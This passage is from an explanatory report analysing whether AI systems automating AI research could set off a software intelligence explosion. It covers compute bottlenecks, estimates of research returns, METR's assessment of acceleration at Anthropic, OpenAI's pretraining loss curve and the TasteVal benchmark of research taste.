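A modest difference in p, the number that Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about, can determine whether this is possible. With p at −0.4 and equal weights, the ceiling is 5.7, so the explosion could not happen however many AI researchers took part. With p at −0.2, slightly more than a hundred times today's labour would give the necessary pace, though in practice it would take more because ideas become harder to find.

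Davidson argues that within his preferred range, from −0.2 to 0, compute bottlenecks make little difference until labour has grown a great deal. This somewhat understates their effect, because with a thousand times the labour, the two ends of the range already differ by a factor of three. Still, both ends allow a pace at least ten times today's, which would be a dramatic change even if the explosion then stalled. So a smaller explosion than the one he defines is more likely than his odds suggest.

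### How four laboratories spent their money

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory number with one from AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They left out the labour of AI systems, which they assume contributed little to research before 2025.

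Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive compared with researchers' wages. A company that then uses twice as much compute per researcher has an elasticity of 1 and still splits its budget between them in the same proportions. If it uses more than twice as much, it is replacing people with compute, and the elasticity is above 1. If it uses less than twice as much, the elasticity is below 1, which suggests that extra compute is not much use without extra people.

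Whitfill and Wu show that, in theory, the conditions for an explosion depend on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. If it is below 1 and research compute is fixed, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion on their own. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion depends on how much further progress each increase in software research effort brings.

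They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers:

- When they measured the scarce input as raw research compute, the elasticity was 2.58. A halving of the relative price of compute went with about six times as much compute per researcher, so compute and labour were good substitutes.
- When they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments, the elasticity was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

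Both results come from the same trend, in which the laboratories spent a shrinking share of their research money on wages and a growing share on compute. A unit of raw compute was becoming much cheaper, so the laboratories seem to have been shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, as a buyer does when one input can replace the other. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by that price, the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, as a buyer does when there is no substitute.

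Both estimates are hard to believe if taken literally. An elasticity of 2.58 means that p is about 0.61. With equal weights, a laboratory that lost all its research compute would still progress at about a third of its former pace, although its staff could no longer test anything. An elasticity of zero means that a laboratory with a fixed number of large experiments would gain nothing from hiring a thousand brilliant researchers. The true elasticity is probably between the two, and could be above or below 1.

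The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of how much compute each laboratory used for research. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make their second estimate badly wrong.

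The second estimate has a more serious problem. To account for the size of the largest models, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the variables that explain research compute per employee, but they had calculated research compute as a third of training compute. Because the two always move together, the analysis fits the data almost perfectly, leaving only differences in staff numbers as evidence of how the laboratories responded to prices.

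The first estimate, which uses raw compute, is also sensitive to how compute is priced. Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of calculating costs, and describe the results as similar throughout. The near-frontier estimate did stay close to zero or below it, but the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they priced compute differently. A value below 1 restores the ceiling in theory. With equal weights, however, the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace, too high to matter in the early stages of an explosion.

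A year later, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. This would replace the least reliable number in Whitfill and Wu's data with a reported figure.

Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials so that they don't have to infer the elasticity from prices. A laboratory could, for example, give some teams extra computing power and others extra AI agents, then compare how much each group achieved. But if a team got ten times the labour, researchers would have to distinguish a 2.4-fold increase in pace from a 3.2-fold one to tell whether p was −0.4 or 0. The difference becomes obvious only with hundreds or thousands of times the labour, and a laboratory with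 that much would already be well into the process it was trying to predict.

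## Can AI software improve itself fast enough on fixed hardware?

Even if laboratories could run every experiment they needed on their existing chips, a software intelligence explosion might still fizzle out because new ideas become harder to find. But when AI systems do the research, each software improvement also gives the laboratory more or better researchers. Progress speeds up only if this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

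### More researchers, harder problems

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. A company has enough chips to run one copy of an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies.

Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second, and four need four and a half months for the third. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the first three doublings take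 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of doublings would take eight months in total.

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that its ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because the outcome depends on how much harder they are getting to find.

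The returns to software research, r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If researchers did as much work in the past three years as in all earlier years combined, and software became four times as efficient in that time, r is 2. Eth and Davidson also count a new capability as a doubling if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number of AI copies would.

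The formula for the speed of the loop follows from this definition. Let E be cumulative effort and S be software efficiency, with S = Eʳ in suitable units. To double S, the AI researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. They also work twice as fast after each doubling, because their output is proportional to S. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

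time for the next doubling = time for this doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows the results if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 6 months | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.25 | 2.6 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 17 months |

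If r stayed at 1.25 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months. That cannot happen, because no software could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. As software approaches the best its hardware allows, r must fall to zero, and progress slows once r drops below 1. New models and experiments also take time to run.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. They guess that leading AI systems were improving by roughly that much each year when they wrote, through better hardware and higher spending as well as better software.

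### Estimating r from past research

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson apply this to computer algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of about 4, though they warn that this estimate needs particular caution.

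Eth and Davidson's evidence on AI comes mainly from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, which estimates r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is higher, between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out gains from new capabilities and better scaffolds. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments.

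The vision estimate is uncertain partly because it measures effort by the number of researchers, whose average ability may have changed. It also concerns the computation needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the computation needed to run one.

A high r alone does not cause an explosion. Davidson has estimated r for computer hardware at about 5 to 7, higher than almost any estimate for software. Yet hardware progress under Moore's Law never became explosive, because better chips did not multiply the number of chip engineers.

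### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated a company that has fully automated AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its cognitive labour by 900. They estimate from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

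They then estimate r by starting with the figure for computer vision and making five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and better prompts add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives to open up new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
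| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for r. They give about a 60 per cent chance that r starts above 1.

Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn over a lifetime. Human learning is also inefficient, because people spend much of their time on irrelevant things and evolution could not freely redesign the brain. They conclude that training could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient, which is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They acknowledge that such gains would far exceed any on record. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early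 language model, fell about a hundredfold in three years.

The simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. These figures refer to total progress. Recently, about half of that has come from better software and half from more computing power, so a company with fixed hardware would need six years' worth of software progress to match three years of total progress.

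The initial jump accounts for more of this result than the loop does. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only about 23 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same computers. At their median values, the formula becomes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)). With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. But software progress at eight times its recent pace gives four years of total progress per year, even without further acceleration.

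The size of that jump depends on how much scarce compute slows progress. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which puts no ceiling on the pace. With an elasticity of 0.71 and equal weights, the ceiling would be about 5.7 times today's pace, and even unlimited AI labour would produce slightly less than three years of total progress in a year.

### Counting compute as part of the effort

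Davidson and Houlden lower r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for compute no longer growing. A different calculation lowers r by two-thirds, which makes software progress slow down instead of accelerating.

The harsher calculation treats research effort as a mixture of labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the elasticity is 1 and companies spend their money efficiently, raising labour by 1 per cent raises research effort by only about a third of 1 per cent. With compute fixed, r therefore falls to about a third of its previous value. The estimate of 1.4 for computer vision becomes about 0.5, and even a value of 2.8 falls just below 1. If Davidson and Houlden had used this adjustment and kept all their others,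 their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

Their smaller cut relies partly on the argument that the number of near-frontier experiments was not growing anyway. The right cut depends on how much researchers can learn from experiments that use less compute. Nobody has measured that well enough to choose between a cut of a quarter and a cut of two-thirds.

### How far today's loop falls short

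Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a gain in AI capability makes research productive enough to produce the next gain with no increase in staff or hardware. Their model does not need to describe how labour and compute combine. Naam cites it in his chart of this loop's strength, and in September 2026 he calculated that the loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

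Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

- The return to research effort is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.
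- The gain in research productivity from each additional point is the least certain of the three. With the other two values, it must be at least 15 per cent.

To estimate the last quantity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers little help at the start. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which implies a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably below 9 per cent.

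On the 9 per cent figure, the loop is within a factor of two of sustaining itself, much closer than Naam estimates. If the threshold is 15 per cent, Naam's five- to tenfold shortfall means that each point adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent. All 16 points together would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is not absurdly low. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Gains of that size would make the loop about four to seven times too weak to sustain itself. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster work by one person may not speed up a whole laboratory by the same amount.

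An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were almost useless for research. The latest point may therefore be worth much more than the average. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

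Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about its argument because it rests on many assumptions. Naam had also argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but in November METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, even without a self-sustaining loop.

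### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. He argues that runaway self-improvement requires AI models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to lead to a larger one, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three. He thinks AI models will become central to their own development, but that more of the work will be repetitive or wasted as laboratories add agents and computing power. Lambert calls this "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

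One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single measurable number. An agent can run experiments all day to reduce a model's errors on a test, but the model with the fewest errors is not always the most useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.

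Cunningham and colleagues show how such narrow progress can produce a brief spurt. If AI can improve only one part of a training process, progress stalls once the other part accounts for most of the cost.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research is much more like mathematics than this argument implies. AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem within a few years, because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. Patel argues that AI research also has results that a computer can check. His argument is convincing for tasks such as making training cheaper, where a program can measure success. It is less convincing for Lambert's example of combining many improvements, because a change may do harm that no existing test measures.

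Lambert does not estimate the size of the losses, which matters because a constant loss would only delay an explosion. If half the research effort were always wasted, each doubling would take twice as long, but each would still be shorter than the last whenever r was above 1. Growth would become linear only if the losses increased as AI systems improved. Davidson and Houlden already account for some of this by assuming that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), written six months later, Lambert accepts that thousands of agents can work fairly productively in a laboratory, but thinks the culture of the leading laboratories exaggerates the dangers.

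### Waiting for the next model to train

The formula for doubling times assumes that AI researchers benefit from every improvement immediately. But many improvements take effect only when the company trains a new model, and training the most powerful models occupies large data centres for months. This training time is part of the loop's generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity by a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

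In the example with r at 1.25, efficiency would reach infinity after about 23 months if every improvement took effect immediately. If the AI researchers must instead wait three months for each new model, and work at a constant speed in the meantime, their software is about 430 times as efficient after 24 months as at the start. If each model takes six months, the software is only about 80 times as efficient. Growth still accelerates in both cases, because each new model brings a larger gain than the one before, but efficiency never reaches infinity.

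Companies can shorten training by giving up some capability. Eth and Davidson write that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use the whole gain to build a much more powerful model in the same two months, or it could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They add that scaffolds, prompts and short periods of fine-tuning can improve AI systems without training a new model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it.

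Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which some software progress went into making training faster, and their main forecast barely changed. One reason is that compressing three years of progress into one does not require infinite growth.

### Algorithms that need larger computers

Fixed hardware may also reduce the gains from each new algorithm. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power they need to reach the same performance. They often assume that a better algorithm helps by the same proportion on a small computer as on a large one.

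Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group tested this assumption and found that most of the measured gains grow with compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's group estimated that algorithms for the initial training of language models improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates compound to about an 8-fold gain at small scale and a 100-fold gain at the largest. Much of the apparent improvement in software was therefore available only to laboratories that kept buying more chips.

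Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could do to the loop. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the computing power used for training and C the resulting capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

As long as the quality of the algorithms, A, is below T, doubling it doubles capability. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more computing power. Even a million brilliant AI researchers could not then improve their own abilities, because the algorithms they invented would need computers that nobody had built yet.

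Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, and Davidson and Houlden allowed for the problem. They lowered r from 3 to 1.7 based on a comparison of two measures of progress in image recognition, one of which held performance fixed. The MIT figures suggest a larger reduction. In logarithmic terms, growth of 1.5 times a year is about 44 per cent as fast as growth of 2.5 times a year, which would lower r from 3 to about 1.3. The last adjustment in Davidson and Houlden's table, for worsening returns, would then bring r to about 0.9 instead of 1.2.

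This calculation is rough because the hardware in a software intelligence explosion would be fixed at an enormous size. Laboratories may not yet have found all the algorithms that work well on data centres as large as today's, and AI researchers could discover them without new chips.

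## What do the AI laboratories' own results show so far?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use numbers from factories, computer vision and surveys because outsiders know little about how AI laboratories do their research. The laboratories know how much labour and compute they use and how quickly their unreleased models are improving. In late 2026 they shared some of this information with outsiders, which helps show whether a shortage of compute has held progress back.

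### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an unusually close study of one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

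The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. But if Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, 1.9 may be a better guide to its progress than 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

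METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

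Outsiders cannot check that finding about bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

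Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

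### A jump, a late start or a real acceleration?

The scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with the same pace before and after it, though Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If so, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain from a new family of models, and the lasting change of pace is smaller than METR's 1.9.

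*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by another LessWrong user, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. Anthropic may therefore have received the same boost from large-scale training in reasoning a year later.

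This explanation fits METR's view that other factors contributed to the change in late 2025, but it fits less easily with METR's judgement that AI is now the main reason progress remains fast. METR saw internal data on both main stages of training and could have looked for a late boost of this kind, but readers of the public report have to take its judgement on trust.

### Did research compute grow as well?

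AI that speeds up researchers gives them more ideas to test, which makes research compute more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

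pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI counts as making labour four times as fast if it is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything at four times the speed, including meetings and thinking.

If AI multiplies labour by four and research compute stays the same, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If compute also quadruples, the pace rises by a factor of 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4. The company has a good reason to buy the extra compute, because with four times the labour, an additional chip adds about 2.1 times as much progress as it did before. If the price of chips stays the same, the company gains by buying more until an extra chip adds only as much progress as it did originally. By this formula, that happens when compute has also quadrupled.

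When labour and compute grow by the same factor, their exponents are their shares of the credit, 55 per cent for labour and 45 per cent for compute. Splitting the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI in these proportions gives 44 per cent to AI itself and 36 per cent to research compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

This argument concerns computing power for experiments, so METR's finding about training compute does not address it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, reasoning that Anthropic can assign more compute to research. One employee METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

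Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. The inference assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since a laboratory must buy more chips or take them away from training and customers. According to Barlark, AI would deserve 80 per cent of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an extra unit rose about two and a half times with each doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips around. But for AI to deserve the same 80 per cent, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the worthwhile adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that constantly has to decide how to use its compute.

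METR and Tadepalli may disagree more about how to assign credit than about what happened. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made it worth buying, AI in one sense caused the increases in both labour and compute. Separating the effects of the two increases still matters for predicting what happens when chips run short. If AI doubled labour and Anthropic doubled research compute in response, progress would be twice as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

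A company can move chips to research only until its other uses have none left. If experiments use a quarter of its computing power, for example, it can at most quadruple that amount, and to do so it would have to stop training large models and serving customers. After that, research compute can grow no faster than the company's total supply. Tadepalli concludes that the argument supports regulations that restrict research compute, because limiting it would also limit how much AI labour could achieve.

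Better records could show how much research compute grew. Whitfill and Wu had to guess this number for earlier years, and could not tell how easily labour replaces compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces a measure of how the company divides its compute and gives current figures. Repeating the measurement over time would show whether experiments are taking a growing share.

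### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in "Perplexity and Intelligence". Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one half every time, its loss is −ln(½), or about 0.69. A better model gives the correct pieces higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

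Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

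METR notes that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest that progress slows rather than accelerates. Under these laws, each equal reduction in loss requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last. A sudden acceleration therefore requires a rapid improvement in methods, a rapid increase in computing power, or both, and the loss figures do not distinguish between these causes.

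The change may have a largely human explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 the company fixed its problems, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model then in development as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then apply this research using computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim this is definitely what happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI with the change should first rule it out.

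If gw is right, the break is good evidence that extra hardware can produce a burst of progress, but poor evidence that AI labour can do so on fixed hardware. Pachocki also expects much of AI's contribution to come in the future. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

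The size of the break is uncertain too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the break is an artefact of measurement, but reports that Toby Ord is concerned it might be and that OpenAI admits the test sample was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its early progress would look slower than it was and the later acceleration too large.

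Capability can rise a great deal while loss stays about the same. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but the company kept improving its models by another method, much as Davidson expected laboratories to do when one input ran short.

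For the same reason, faster progress in pretraining need not speed up overall capability by as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss data show a break when two capability indices do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss is measured on one small piece of text at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of such pieces before it answers.

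In December, Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its own loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. A limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could use the delay to find better training methods.

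### TasteVal: more progress from each experiment

The loss curves and the Anthropic data cannot show how well better thinking makes up for scarce compute, because thinking and compute changed at the same time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) held compute fixed and measured how efficiently AI models and human experts use experiments, an ability they call experimental research taste.

Their benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate AI coder, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours within 120 hours of real time.

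Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coder and budget, and the best human result became the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2, meaning its better choices help as much as a chip twice as fast would.

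The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since then. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the AI coder, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

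So AI can already replace some experimental compute with better decisions, at least on small tasks. A simpler way to improve decisions is to have the AI think more between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with Claude Opus 5.0, it used experiments about 1.4 times as efficiently and cost 53 per cent more, though the uncertainty range included no gain. The 1.4 figure also leaves out the computing power used for the extra thinking.

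The models' final results did not improve at the same accelerating rate. Relative to the experts, the scores that models reached with the full 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and a statistical test found no significant change in that rate in December 2025. Models were quickly getting better at reaching a given result with fewer resources, but they improved more slowly at reaching better results. The ability to reach better results may matter more to a laboratory trying to improve on the best existing methods.

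The models succeeded without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Many only tuned known recipes, and others combined or modified existing methods, but none contained a structural component new to the literature. The human experts did not produce one either, so this result is little evidence of whether AI is worse than people. But the benchmark cannot show whether the trend would continue if progress depended on new ideas.

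Real research also lacks the quick, reliable scores that TasteVal provides. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own ways of measuring progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The strongest human researchers were also better at judging whether a small gain was real. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. One leading model, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment.

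TasteVal's contestants run experiments one at a time on a single chip, learning from each before they choose the next. A multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching the same result in half the time, not with half as many chips. A laboratory with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once, and nobody knows whether good judgement saves as much compute there.

Even so, TasteVal changes the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who, like Naam, found today's loop too weak to sustain itself. In their model, more capable AI helps research only by getting more work out of the computing power that runs AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add the benefit of better experiments, which makes each unit of experimental compute about 15 per cent more productive for every point on the Epoch index. They then calculate that a fully automated laboratory could sustain its own progress across most of the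 range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and it would not do so under any of them if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

### What happens at ten or a hundred times the labour?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. In the personal essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace.

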